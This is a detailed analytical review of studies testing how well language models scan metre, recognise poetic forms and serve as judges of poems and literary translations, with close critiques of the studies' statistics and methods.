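DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, but R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Reasoning therefore probably explains much of the jump from 8.3% to 84.8%. In its working, R1 often converts characters to pinyin and compares the parts of each syllable. However, the small model Qwen3-8B did worse on this task with reasoning switched on, because it tended to repeat itself.

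The result is relevant to LLM judges, although it concerns writing rhymes rather than judging them. A judge that gives a mark straight away may fail to use phonetic knowledge that it would use if it worked through the line first.

### Scanning a line

Scansion tests more directly whether a model can detect faults in metre. In *Who Can Scan a Verse?*, Calegario and Valença had 24 models divide 500 lines of Portuguese verse into metrical syllables and mark the stresses. Portuguese metre counts syllables only up to the last stressed one in a line, and a vowel at the end of one word often merges with a vowel at the start of the next.

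Among models without special training, Claude Opus 4.6 did best after seeing three worked examples. On average it got 74.1% of the syllables in a line right, but it got only 25.8% of lines exactly right. One misplaced hyphen is enough to fail a line. Where it divided the syllables correctly, it marked 94.4% of the stresses correctly. It had more trouble with merged vowels, finding 67.6% of them. Versions of GPT-4.1 trained on 7,040 scanned lines got about 82% of lines exactly right.

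The line "Verdade, que entre vós se há confundido" has ten metrical syllables if "que en-" and "se há" each count as one. Claude Opus 4.6 merged the first pair but not the second, which gives eleven. A judge that made this mistake would fault a correct line. The reference answers came from a rule-based program, not human experts, so some of the supposed errors may be legitimate alternative readings.

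Calegario and Valença also tried nine reasoning models on ten lines, and none reproduced a single line exactly. This is weak evidence of how well the models understand metre. GPT-5 Nano used up its output limit on reasoning and returned nothing for eight of the ten lines, and another model's answers broke off partway through. DeepSeek-R1 mostly divided the syllables correctly but made enough mistakes in boundaries and stresses that no line matched exactly. Calegario and Valença expect that a larger output limit or a different prompt would recover many of the lines.

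In *TrochAIc*, Glaser gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a scansion of Shakespeare's Sonnet 116 and asked it to scan Sonnet 129. Claude gave the expected metrical pattern for six of the fourteen lines, while a small model trained on eighteenth-century verse did so for eleven. Claude had the most trouble with lines that open with a stress. For example, "Mad in pursuit and in possession so" starts with a strong position followed by a weak one, then returns to the usual weak-strong pattern. Claude reversed the pattern for the whole line, which put the stressed syllables "-suit" and "-sess-" in weak positions.

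It also sometimes miscounted syllables, marking eleven in "Past reason hated as a swallowed bait", which has ten. But the comparison uses only one poem. The reference scansion came from software, with human corrections, and the smaller model was trained on the same software's output, which gave it an advantage.

### How far the older failures still hold

Most of these results come from models that their developers have since replaced, so the scores for GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet don't show how well a current judge detects rhyme. Tiryaki's test, from November 2026, includes newer models. It gave them lines by three Ottoman poets of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, in plain modern spelling and without naming the metre. With worked examples, Claude Opus 5.5 scanned 63.6% of the lines with every syllable correct, while a program trained for the task reached 77.6%. If errors were independent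 from line to line, Opus would scan a ten-line poem without a mistake about once in 90 tries.

The same models did much better with more information. To create the reference answers, Tiryaki gave Claude Opus 5.5, ChatGPT 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the metre and a scholarly spelling that marks the long vowels. Any two of them agreed on every detail of 66% to 79% of the lines, and they agreed on nearly all individual syllables. Tiryaki, who reads the metre, checked 200 of the lines that the models had settled and accepted 95.5%. Much of the difficulty in the first test therefore came from having to identify the metre and from information missing in the spelling. Opus's own score may be slightly too high because it helped to write the answers.

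This second setup is closer to the situation of a judge that knows which form the poet was asked to use. The models had to label the liberties that poets take, such as reading a long vowel as short. But all the lines came from established poets writing in a known metre, so the models did not have to tell correct lines from lines with metrical mistakes. Knowing the metre could even make that harder, if a model reads a faulty line as though it fit.

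Models therefore still made scansion errors in late 2026, at least where spelling obscures pronunciation. Tiryaki's figures should not be applied to English, because the difficulty there is stress and models have been trained on far more English verse.

### Naming a form and verifying it

Models did well on a much earlier test of form. Walsh and colleagues gave six models more than 4,100 poems, mostly in English, and asked them to choose each poem's form from a list. Given only the text, five of the six had an F1 of at least 0.92 on sonnets. GPT-4 reached 0.87 on sestinas, which repeat the same six line-ending words in an intricate order. The task was not trivial, since only 67% of 15 literature scholars recognised the sonnet in a short survey.

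A model can identify a sonnet or a sestina without analysing its metre. Fourteen lines and the vocabulary of a love poem suggest a sonnet, and repeated words suggest a sestina. When the researchers supplied only the title and author, every model scored at least 0.85 on sonnets. More than 40% of the sonnets had the word "sonnet" in the title, and GPT-4 had memorised 41% of all the poems. The first or last line alone was enough for an F1 of at least 0.70.

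Matthew Rohrer's "Poem Written with Buson" is labelled a "haiku", though it is much longer than usual and does not follow the familiar 5-7-5 syllable pattern. Five of the six models called it a haiku. Their answer matched the label, but they could not have reached it by verifying that pattern.

Blank verse is harder to identify from its layout, because only its metre separates it from free verse. GPT-4's F1 score for blank verse was 0.75 on poems it had memorised and 0.36 on the others, while GPT-4o's scores were 0.90 and 0.57. This drop is what one would expect if the models often recognised the poem instead of detecting its metre, though other differences between the two groups of poems could contribute.

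Much smaller models can also distinguish verse from prose without being given the metre. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than Words*, trained versions of BERT, a 2018 model, to separate sentences of poetry from sentences of novels. In English, BERT reached an F1 of 0.97 from the words alone. Across six languages, adding the stress pattern to the input improved results for most of the models they tried, which suggests that those models had not fully extracted the pattern from the words.

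An LLM judge can therefore correctly classify a poem as a sonnet but fail to detect that half its lines don't scan. Verifying the form would require it to identify which lines break the metre, and where.

### When poor detection explains a high mark

Poor detection can make a judge too harsh as well as too generous. A judge that misses the rhyme between "praise" and "days" will mark a good poem down, and so will one that counts eleven syllables in a correct ten-syllable line. A judge might also penalise normal, skilful variation if it treated GPT-4o's regular metre as the standard. Glaser found three unstressed positions in a row in 41% of lines in a large collection of eighteenth-century pentameter, but in only 5% of lines in GPT-4o's blank verse.

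High marks for broken form need a further explanation, such as that judges tend to assume the expected pattern is there. The model that read a ballad as couplets made this kind of error. A judge that recognises the outline of a regulated Chinese poem, eight lines of five characters, might assume that the tones are right without checking them. Checking them would be harder than Phun-Bench's tasks, because the tonal rules of Tang verse follow medieval pronunciation, which differs from modern Mandarin.

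These two kinds of failure should affect marks differently. Random mistakes in scansion would lower the marks of some good poems and raise those of some bad ones, while assuming that a poem follows its form would mainly raise the marks of bad ones. Either failure could partly explain the marks given by Ma and colleagues' judges, whose prompt named tonal pattern and rhyme. Neither would explain a high mark from the judges in *Shaer* for a poem with broken metre, because their task did not include metre.

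## How far do LLM judges and expert readers disagree about form?

Two recent studies collected marks for form from both LLM judges and expert readers, with different results. Ma and colleagues' six LLM judges largely missed one model's broken prosody in Chinese. *POEMetric* (Li, Wang and Wilkinson, 2026) used a stronger judge on English poems, and that judge's average marks for form were close to the experts'.

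### Six models judging one another's Tang poems

Ma and colleagues had six open models, released in 2023 and 2024, write poems in the style of the Tang dynasty. Five of the six have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each request specified one of four forms, and one each of five poets to imitate, five themes, five emotions and five images. The forms were the four-line quatrain and the eight-line regulated verse, each with either five or seven characters to a line. The requests covered every combination, so each model received 2,500 and the six wrote 15,000 poems in all.

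Each of the six models then judged all the models' poems, including its own, on prosody, theme, emotion, imagery and language. The judges gave no reasons for their marks. Some gave much higher marks than others, with Mistral averaging 4.64 and Qwen 3.86. The other models had rated the poems by Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma highest, so the researchers drew 50 poems from each of those three. Two scholars of classical Chinese poetry marked these 150 poems on the same five criteria, without seeing the models' names.

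The judges had placed the three models nearly level, but the experts gave Qwen's poems an average of 4.53, Gemma's 3.76 and DeepSeek's 3.72. Prosody accounts for most of Gemma's deficit, since its poems averaged 1.72 on that criterion and Qwen's 4.46. If the overall figures are plain averages of the five criteria, Gemma averaged 4.27 on the other four and Qwen 4.55. A judge that matched the experts on those four but ignored prosody would therefore have put Gemma about 0.3 points behind Qwen instead of nearly 0.8, and the judges' actual scores were close to that smaller gap.

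The judges' failure to notice weak form does not fully explain their scores for DeepSeek. Its prosody was also weak, but the experts found its poems middling on the other criteria too, and the judges still rated it nearly as high as Qwen.

### Faults that anyone could count

Gemma's worst faults were mostly in the number and length of lines rather than in tones. It routinely wrote seven-character quatrains regardless of the requested form. When asked for five-character regulated verse on a nostalgic theme, which means eight lines of five characters, it wrote four lines of seven. The four forms appeared equally often in the requests, so a model that always wrote seven-character quatrains would get the form wrong three times in four.

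Gemma also put English words into Chinese lines. In one quatrain about fallen flowers and lost heroes, the second line ends with "blown". Regulated verse rhymes on the even lines, so the English word falls where the rhyme should be.

The judges had the name of the requested form, so they could have noticed these faults by counting the lines and characters or spotting the Latin letters, without knowing medieval Chinese pronunciation. Weak knowledge of sound limits models when they scan a line, but it is a poor explanation for the judges' failure here.

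The prompt's wording may be a better explanation, because its definition of prosody doesn't mention the number of lines or characters. A judge that took this definition literally could give a decent quatrain a high mark for prosody even though the request was for regulated verse. It might deduct points for the wrong form under "imagery and structure", or not at all. The experts evidently read the criterion more broadly, though no reading of it would justify "blown".

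DeepSeek sometimes failed to produce a poem. When asked for a five-character quatrain about homesickness in the style of Li Bai, it returned a prose commentary on Li Bai's own poem about moonlight. Other outputs combined famous lines by several poets, including Mao Zedong. The judges still ranked DeepSeek in the top three, though the study does not give their marks for each of these examples.

### What the correlations show

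Ma and colleagues also measured whether the judges ranked individual poems in the same order as the experts. The table gives Spearman's rho between the expert mark and the average of the six judges' marks.

| Poems by | Prosody | Theme | Emotion | Imagery | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models (150 poems) | 0.196 | 0.309 | 0.226 | 0.095 | 0.297 |
| Qwen (50) | −0.033 | 0.225 | 0.017 | −0.161 | 0.052 |
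| DeepSeek (50) | 0.097 | 0.152 | 0.354 | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Gemma (50) | −0.176 | 0.622 | 0.304 | 0.113 | 0.604 |

The contrast is most striking in the last row. On Gemma's poems, the judges tracked the experts fairly well on theme (0.622) but not at all on prosody (−0.176). This result comes closest in the study to showing directly that judges follow meaning and ignore form.

Across all 150 poems the contrast is much smaller, with 0.309 for theme and 0.196 for prosody, both of which are weak. The judges did worst on imagery, at 0.095, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they grade content well and are especially weak on form. Theme is higher than prosody for each of the three models, but for DeepSeek the gap is only 0.055.

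Sampling error is large at these sample sizes. The rough 95% intervals here use the usual approximation, which converts ρ to artanh ρ, with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), and then converts the interval back. For all 150 poems, the intervals are 0.16 to 0.45 for theme and 0.04 to 0.35 for prosody, so they mostly overlap. For Gemma's 50 poems, they are 0.42 to 0.77 for theme and −0.43 to 0.11 for prosody, which do not overlap. The difference between theme and prosody in Gemma's poems is therefore unlikely to be chance, but it comes from one model with unusual faults.

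In the prosody column, the figure for all the poems together is higher than the figure for any single model's poems. That can happen if the judges could not rank the poems within each model's set but gave somewhat higher prosody marks to the sets the experts preferred. So the judges may have noticed a little of the difference between Qwen and Gemma, though far less than the experts did.

### Marks near the floor and the ceiling

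A correlation can be low because the measured values barely vary. *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* (2026) reports an extreme case from medicine, in which the wearable's blood-oxygen readings correlated poorly with those of a reference device. The volunteers were healthy young adults, and nearly all had the same oxygen level. When values vary so little, the correlation falls towards zero even if the two instruments agree closely, and changing one reading out of twenty shifts it noticeably.

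Some figures in the Tang table have this problem. The experts gave Qwen's poems an average of 4.96 for imagery. Over 50 poems, that is two points short of full marks, so all but one or two poems must have received a 5. The correlation of −0.161 depends entirely on those one or two poems and is almost no evidence of whether the judges can assess imagery. The imagery scores therefore cannot support Ma and colleagues' view that the judges missed what the experts valued, which they base on the lack of any significant correlation for Qwen.

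Gemma's prosody marks, by contrast, cluster at the low end of the scale. They average 1.72 across 50 poems, which makes a total of 36 points above the minimum of 1 per poem. Each mark of 3 or more accounts for at least two of those points, so at most 18 poems scored 3 or more, and at least 32 scored 1 or 2.

Bunched marks don't account for the contrast with theme, though. Gemma's theme marks averaged 4.56 out of 5, which is 22 points short of full marks in total across the 50 poems, so at least 28 poems scored 5. The experts had no more room to separate the poems on theme than on prosody, yet the correlation for theme was 0.622.

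A more serious limit is that each poem has only one expert mark. According to the paper's methods section, a single expert marked each poem, but according to an appendix, one of the lead authors and a project collaborator marked the sample and settled disagreements by discussion. Either way, the data can't show how closely two experts marking independently would have agreed. If their prosody marks had correlated at only 0.4, a judge's correlation of 0.196 would look less poor. A poem in the wrong form with an English word in it is easy to mark, but most differences between poems are finer.

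The averages are stronger evidence of disagreement than the correlations, because bunched scores and sampling cannot explain why the experts gave Gemma's prosody very low marks while the judges rated Gemma and Qwen nearly equal.

### Judges that agree with one another

The six judges' marks were also most consistent with one another on prosody. This doesn't show that the judges were reliable, because they could all be wrong. Ma and colleagues first take the consistency as a sign that the models had developed reliable criteria for form, but their own expert marks are evidence against that interpretation.

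They call the result an echo chamber, in which models trained on similar data reinforce the same mistaken standard. This could plausibly explain Gemma's marks, but some of the evidence they give is weak. They report that the models' poems are very similar in meaning, with embedding similarities above 0.94, but this concerns what the models write, not how they judge. They also treat the fact that differences between judges change from one generator to the next as a sign of an echo chamber. An echo chamber should produce the opposite pattern, because judges with a shared standard and different levels of generosity would differ by about the same amount on every generator.

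In the abstract of the published version, from July 2026, Ma and colleagues also go further than their data when they conclude that LLMs "systematically overrate" machine-written poems that imitate the usual patterns but break strict prosodic rules. This fairly describes how these six judges rated Gemma's poems, but their ratings can't show whether a stronger judge would do the same.

### A stronger judge on English poems

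Li and colleagues began with 1,309 English poems from two online collections and kept the 203 whose metre and rhyme a program recognised as regular. The set contains 95 ballads and 71 sonnets, and the other 37 poems are ghazals, limericks, pantoums, sestinas and villanelles. They turned each poem into a request that named its form and theme and, where they applied, its metre and rhyme scheme. Thirty models each answered all 203 requests, producing 6,090 poems.

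The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the request and the poem and rated its agreement with ten statements on a scale of 1 to 5. One statement was that the poem "follows the given prompt in terms of form, including meter and rhyme". Others covered theme, vocabulary, imagery and whether this was a good poem. The judge also had to write three short comments.

Seven people with backgrounds in poetry or English literature, including professional poets and professors, answered the same questions about 58 of the poems. The survey asked them to respond directly and personally, without looking anything up. It offered each of them ten poems, so there were at most 70 ratings in total, and at least 46 of the 58 poems must have had only one. Like the Tang study, *POEMetric* therefore can't show how far its experts would have agreed with each other on the same poem.

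Li and colleagues chose Gemini after a pilot with three candidates. They measured agreement as 2A / (n₁ + n₂), where A is the number of matching ratings and n₁ and n₂ are how many ratings each side gave. When both sides rate the same items, this is the share of ratings that match.

| Rater | Agreement with experts | Average mark for overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | | 2.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.662 | 3.00 |
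| GPT-4o | 0.548 | 3.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.438 | 4.26 |

The higher a judge's scores were, the less they agreed with the experts' scores. Although DeepSeek-R1 is a large reasoning model, its scores averaged almost two points higher than the experts' on a five-point scale. A researcher who had picked it as the judge would have reported severe score inflation in English poetry.

The pilot also compared how widely each judge spread its quality marks, since a judge that gives every poem a 4 is of little use. The standard deviation was 0.63 for Gemini, about 0.2 for each of the other two, and 1.09 for the experts. The experts' figure is probably not comparable with Gemini's. Gemini's 0.63 is exactly the standard deviation of the eight averages it gave to the human poets and seven of the models, while the experts' 1.09 is too large to be a standard deviation of averages and presumably describes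 single poems. Across the six sets of poems with published averages from both Gemini and the experts, the standard deviation is 0.50 for Gemini and 0.56 for the experts. On this like-for-like comparison, Gemini looks better than Li and colleagues claimed, though most of the spread in both cases comes from rating the human poems well above the models'.

The study's main validation of its judge is the same agreement score of 0.662 that it used to choose that judge from three candidates. Choosing the highest score tends to overstate agreement, so the score on a new set of poems would probably be somewhat lower.

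### Close on form, generous on everything around it

The experts' averages cover human poets and five models. The table sets them beside Gemini's.

| Poems by | Form: judge | Form: experts | Theme: judge | Theme: experts | Quality: judge | Quality: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.26 | 4.10 | 4.99 | 4.40 | 3.11 | 2.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.74 | 3.88 | 4.99 | 4.13 | 2.93 | 2.25 |
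| GPT-4o | 3.70 | 3.50 | 4.95 | 4.00 | 2.97 | 1.88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.41 | 3.00 | 4.98 | 4.00 | 2.90 | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14 | 3.50 | 4.98 | 3.90 | 3.20 | 2.40 |
| Human poets | | | | | 4.22 | 3.46 |

On form, the judge scored three models higher than the experts did and two lower, so the averages across all five are close, at 3.65 for the judge and 3.60 for the experts. Both ranked Gemini and Claude at the top. They disagreed about DeepSeek-R1, which the judge ranked last and the experts placed level with GPT-4o.

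The judge's scores for form also varied widely. Llama 3.3, which has no expert averages, scored only 2.29, almost two points below Gemini. Li and colleagues attribute some of the low scores to models falling back on a familiar pattern, such as rhyming a ballad ABAB when the request specified ABCB. Gemma did much the same in Chinese when it kept writing seven-character quatrains. A strong judge penalised this habit in English, but the six small judges did not penalise it in Chinese.

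The judge gave almost everything full marks for theme. Its averages for the seven models range from 4.91 to 4.99, and for the five models that the experts also rated, its marks average about 0.9 higher than theirs. The paper's text states the opposite, that the human evaluators tended to give higher marks for theme than Gemini did. This must be a mistake, because the chart and the abstract both give 4.99 as the judge's mark, and none of the experts' averages is above 4.40.

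Correcting the slip changes the conclusion. On average, this judge was well calibrated on form but too generous about meaning. If it gives a poem undeserved credit, that is because the poem is on topic, not because the judge fails to lower the separate score for metre.

The judge also inflated overall quality, scoring every set of poems between 0.68 and 1.09 points higher than the experts did. Both ranked the human poets first and DeepSeek-R1 second but differed on the rest. The judge put Gemini's own poems third, while the experts put them second to last. This is weak evidence that Gemini favours its own writing, because it overrated GPT-4o's poems by slightly more. It also recognised 80 of the 203 human poems or their authors' styles, which might have raised their marks, but its gap with the experts was no larger for human poems than for the models'.

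None of these averages is precise. The judge's averages cover 203 poems per model, while the experts' are consistent with only eight or ten ratings per model. Changing one expert's rating by a point would move the experts' average for that model by about 0.1, so some of the differences in the table may reflect which poems the experts happened to see.

Matching averages can also hide disagreement about individual poems. *POEMetric* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.378 and a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.361, but both combine all ten questions. Some of that agreement could come from the judge and the readers both giving most of the models' poems high marks for theme and low ones for individuality. Neither figure shows how well the judge ordered poems by form, which the Tang study measured at 0.196.

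Li and colleagues defend 0.378 by comparing it with a correlation of 0.41 between two human reviewers of scientific papers. People do disagree too, but disagreement between reviewers of papers is only a rough guide to disagreement between readers of sonnets.

### The program that passed half of the best model's poems

Besides LLM judges and expert readers, *POEMetric* uses a rule-based program to assess form. The program looks up each word's stresses and sounds in a pronunciation dictionary. For villanelles, sestinas and other forms with fixed repetition or rhyme, it first checks that structure. If the request specifies a metre, at least 70% of the lines must fit it. If the program checks a rhyme scheme, the match must also reach 70%. A poem fails if it misses any of these requirements.

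By this test, 50% of Gemini's poems and 47% of Claude's had the right form. The judge and the experts also scored these two models highest. But the judge gave Gemini's poems an average of 4.26 out of 5 for form and the experts gave them 4.10, even though half of the poems failed the test.

The two results can both be right because they measure different things. A sonnet with ten regular lines out of fourteen (71%) passes, while one with nine (64%) fails. A reader would hardly notice the difference and might give both poems a 4. Gemini could therefore have a pass rate of one half and an average mark above 4 if many of its poems fell just short.

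The program can also be wrong, since a strict metrical template rejects many good lines. Only 203 of the original 1,309 human poems, or about 16%, followed a pattern that the program recognised. Some of the others were surely irregular on purpose, but it is hard to believe that published poets get the form wrong that often.

The judge and the experts may both have been lenient about form. Nobody asked the experts to scan the poems, and asking for a personal response doesn't encourage them to count syllables. If they relied on a general impression that a poem was regular, as a judge might, the two would agree on form without either having checked it. The study doesn't separately measure how closely the experts attended to form, so their agreement alone doesn't show that the judge assessed it correctly.

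The published comparison of form covers only the models' poems. Marks for the human poems could have helped readers interpret the 4.26, because Li and colleagues selected those poems for their regular form, and a careful reader should have marked them high for it.

### Why the two studies differ

The studies are consistent with weak judges missing form and strong ones detecting it, but they don't establish this, because they differed in more than the judge.

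| | Ma and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Six small open models | Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three candidates |
| Poems | Chinese, with tonal rules | English, mostly ballads and sonnets |
| What the judge knows about the form | Its name | Its name, and the metre and rhyme scheme where they apply |
| What the judge returns | Five marks | Ten marks and three comments |
| Experts | Two, from the project itself | Seven outside recruits |

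What the judge is told could matter a great deal. A judge given "ABCB" in the request can compare the rhymes with it directly, but one given only "five-character regulated verse" has to recall the rules. Nearly half of the requests in *POEMetric* were for ballads, so much of a judge's good record on form could come from checking a short rhyme scheme, without assessing the metre at all.

Language is a less convincing explanation for the failures that the Tang study documents best. Tonal rules may well be harder for a model than English stress, but counting eight lines is the same task in Chinese and English. The small judges that missed wrong line counts in the Chinese poems would probably also have missed that an English sonnet had only ten lines.

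The choice of statistic does not fully explain the difference either. *POEMetric* compares average scores for form, which are easier to match than the ranking of individual poems, but the Tang judges also got the averages wrong when they rated Gemma's poems nearly level with Qwen's.

Neither study changes a poem's metre while keeping its meaning, asks the judge to scan the lines before grading them, or compares the marks for form that a weak judge and a strong one give the same poems under the same prompt. Ma and colleagues have released their generated poems, so that last comparison would be easy to run. If a current model gave Gemma's quatrains a low mark for prosody under the original prompt, the weakness of the 2024 judges would be the likely cause. The prompt would be the likely cause if the model gave them a high mark at first and lowered it only once the prompt stated the number of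 lines and characters.

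## Do LLM judges also miss register, style and creative choices?

A translator must keep the source's meaning but can choose the tone, images and wording. Good translations of the same poem therefore differ mainly in style, which makes literary translation a useful test of whether a judge responds to anything besides meaning. It is less useful for testing attention to metre, because most translation studies don't ask raters to check it.

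### Creative shifts and the creativity index

*Creativity Bias* (Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 with professional literary translators as judges of literary translations. The study used six texts of roughly 150 words: a poem and excerpts from a literary short story and a thriller in English, and the same three genres in Russian. The English texts were translated into Dutch and Catalan, and the Russian ones into Dutch, with three versions in each language, for a total of 27 translations. For each set of three, one professional translated the text from scratch, GPT-4o translated it, and a second professional corrected GPT-4o's version (post-editing).

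Doctoral students who also work as translators marked "units of creative potential" in each source, which are places with no routine translation, such as metaphors and idioms. A translation of such a unit is a creative shift if it departs from the idea or image in the source, and a reproduction if it keeps both. In one English sentence, Sally "had emerged" from her book. GPT-4o's Catalan translation says she came out of it, which is a reproduction. The human translator wrote that she lifted her head, which is a creative shift.

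Since a shift can also be a mistake, the professionals marked the errors in each translation and gave "Kudos" to solutions they especially admired. The creativity index combines all of this:

CI = 100 × (creative shifts / units − (error points − Kudos) / words in the source)

Error points are errors weighted by severity. The English poem, Amy Lowell's "Bath", has 172 words, and the published scores imply 24 units. Its post-edited Dutch version has 8 creative shifts, 8 error points and 4 Kudos, so its index is (8/24 − (8 − 4)/172) × 100 = 31.0. The version a professional translated from scratch scores 50.0, and GPT-4o's scores −6.3.

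In this poem, one more creative shift adds 4.2 points to the index and one more error point removes 0.6, so a shift outweighs seven error points. That ratio is the number of words divided by the number of units, so it changes from text to text and doesn't reflect a decision about how much a shift should count relative to an error.

### Errors of accuracy and errors of style

GPT-5.2 marked errors one sentence at a time, with the neighbouring sentences as context. Its prompt listed the same main categories that the professionals used, with register under style.

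| Category | Professionals | GPT-5.2 | Same place and category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 117 | 255 | 52 |
| Style | 111 | 19 | 1 |
| Grammar, spelling and punctuation | 56 | 51 | 8 |

The professionals found almost as many style errors (111) as accuracy errors (117), while four-fifths of the judge's marks were for accuracy. The judge marked 23 of the 111 style errors, but labelled only one as style, 18 as accuracy, and 4 as grammar, spelling or punctuation. It missed the other 88 style errors, compared with 59 of the 117 accuracy errors.

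The prompt may be part of the cause. It included the instruction to "focus on objective errors, not preferences", and a complaint that a phrase is awkward can look like a preference. It also described the task as annotating machine translation, without mentioning that the texts were literary. Under these instructions, a judge that could recognise bad style might still have reported little of it. Gerrits and colleagues chose this combination of prompt and model after trying several of each, but only on selected texts, so the results can't separate the model's weaknesses from the prompt's.

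Human annotators also disagree about where the errors are. Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Two students marking the same literary translations reached 0.37 on average, and a student and a professional reached 0.29. In the Groningen study, only 92 of the judge's 325 marks coincided with a professional's, but the study has no agreement figure for its professionals, so we don't know how many marks a second professional would have matched.

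### Telling a shift from a reproduction

Given the definitions and the list of units in a separate prompt, GPT-5.2 classified each translation of a unit as a creative shift, a reproduction or an omission. It agreed with the doctoral students on 359 of 564 translations (63.6%). Answering "reproduction" every time would have matched the students on 352. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.24.

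The totals for each kind of translation show the problem more clearly.

| | From scratch | Post-edited | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative shifts, doctoral students | 103 | 66 | 35 |
| Creative shifts, GPT-5.2 | 55 | 56 | 54 |
| Errors, professionals | 49 | 80 | 157 |
| Errors, GPT-5.2 | 104 | 110 | 109 |

The human annotators' totals fell steeply from the first column to the last, while GPT-5.2 gave almost the same totals to all three. Gerrits and colleagues describe this as a bias in favour of machine translation, which it is relative to the professionals. But taken alone, the judge's counts look more like those of a rater who can barely tell the three versions apart.

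The professionals' counts may exaggerate the decline. The translators also marked the errors, although nobody marked their own work. For eight of the nine machine translations, the annotator had already translated the same text from scratch and could have been harsher on a version that differed from their own. The annotators of the from-scratch translations had usually post-edited the machine version of the same text. This could explain some of the gap between 49 errors and 157, but probably not all of it, since the doctoral students' counts of creative shifts differ in the same direction.

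Similarity metrics did no better at recognising creativity. None of the nine automatic metrics in the study correlated above 0.2 with the number of creative shifts, and four correlated negatively. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites a review of literary translation in which metrics based on shared words broadly agreed with experts or readers in only one of seven studies.

### Praised solutions that the judge marked as errors

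The professionals gave Kudos to 38 solutions, and GPT-5.2 marked 15 of those as errors, seven of them major. For example, sunshine "pours" in at a bathroom window in Lowell's poem, and the Dutch translation uses "klatert", which means "splashes". A professional gave this Kudos, but GPT-5.2 marked it as an error.

The judge also marked some sensible cultural adaptations as errors. An American "second floor" is one flight up, which Dutch speakers call the first floor. The judge marked "eerste verdieping" (first floor) as an error in the translation from scratch but accepted the same words in the post-edited version. It accepted GPT-4o's literal "tweede verdieping" (second floor) too, although in Dutch that means one storey higher than the original.

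Other examples are less convincing. Gerrits and colleagues say the judge penalised translators for converting feet to metres. But the Catalan translation gives "thirteen feet and two inches" as "quatre metres i deu centímetres" (4.10 metres), and the correct figure is 4.01. A judge looking for objective errors could reasonably object to that.

The judge marked 15 of the 38 praised phrases, or 39%. It made about one mark for every 13 words of source text, so if a typical mark and a typical praised phrase each cover two or three words, they would overlap by chance between a fifth and a third of the time. A professional's praise clearly did not make a phrase less likely to be marked, but the evidence that the judge singled out creative phrases is weaker. Of the 15 marked phrases, 14 came from the English texts. In the translations from Russian, the judge marked only one of 13 praised phrases.

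An LLM judge showed a milder version of the same weakness on culturally specific texts. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026), the judge's scores agreed least with human ratings on cultural adaptation, with a Kendall's tau (another rank correlation) of 0.39. For the other four qualities, including fidelity and naturalness, tau was between 0.45 and 0.47.

### Why a good poem can lose marks

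GPT-5.2 was harsher on the translated poems than the professionals were, marking 137 errors to their 84, although one might expect judges that reward meaning above all to be generous to poems. The totals were much closer in the other two genres. GPT-5.2 marked 95 errors in the short stories and the professionals marked 93, while in the thrillers it marked 93 and they marked 107.

The extra errors in the poems were all in the versions that a professional had worked on. The study's more detailed counts, which differ from its totals by one or two, give this breakdown:

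| Poems | From scratch | Post-edited | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, professionals | 19 | 21 | 46 |
| Errors, GPT-5.2 | 40 | 51 | 45 |

A judge that scores translations by how literal they are may therefore give too much credit to a flat but faithful version. It may also mark down a better version because the translator changed a word for the sake of sound or imagery.

Most of the surplus comes from one poem, though. In the three Dutch versions of Bella Akhmadulina's "Your House", the judge marked 66 errors and the professionals marked 27. In the six versions of Lowell's "Bath", the judge marked 70 and the professionals 59. Akhmadulina's poem is in rhymed, metrical quatrains, while "Bath" is a prose poem with scattered rhymes and no metre. A translator keeping Akhmadulina's rhyme and metre in Dutch would often have to depart from the literal sense, and the judge might count those departures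 as mistranslations.

That would be a direct case of a judge penalising a poem for keeping its form, but the study doesn't report whether the translators kept the rhymes. The judge also marked 24 errors in GPT-4o's version of this poem, compared with the professionals' 14, so the text may have been difficult for it to judge. The professionals gave only two Kudos across the three versions, so few of the extra errors can be solutions they had praised.

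Some of Gerrits and colleagues' figures cast doubt on their conclusion that the judge struggles more with poetry than with the other genres. GPT-5.2 located half of the errors that the professionals marked in poems, compared with a quarter in the stories and thrillers. It made more marks in poems, which gave it more chances to match the professionals, but the share of its marks that matched was also slightly higher, at 31% against 27%.

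The judge also ranked the versions better for poems. When Gerrits and colleagues calculated a creativity index from the judge's marks, the translation from scratch came first for all three poems, as it did with the professionals. (Lowell's poem counts twice, in Dutch and in Catalan.) The same happened for only one of the six stories and thrillers. A judge choosing at random would put the right version first for all three poems about once in 27 tries, so this is only weak evidence of real ability.

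The judge did badly at comparing translations of different poems. Across all 27 translations, its indices had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with the professionals'. Its index for the professional translation of Akhmadulina was −11.4, lower than for GPT-4o's Dutch (17.6) and Catalan (12.4) versions of Lowell. The professionals' indices for these three were 44.7, −6.3 and 4.2. The judge might have helped an editor choose between translations of one poem, but it would have misled an editor comparing translators of different poems.

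With so few texts, one unusual poem can change the result for a whole genre, as Akhmadulina's did. Gerrits and colleagues call the study exploratory and list among its limitations the short texts, the two to four annotators per language pair and the single judge model.

### Can judges recognise register?

When a prompt asks only about formality, even fairly weak models can do well. In *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of 30 texts in each of four languages. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.80 in German, 0.77 in English, 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. Two people's formality ratings typically correlate at between 0.5 and 0.7, so the model was about as good as a person in German and English. The Russian figure is very uncertain, because with only 30 texts its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.64.

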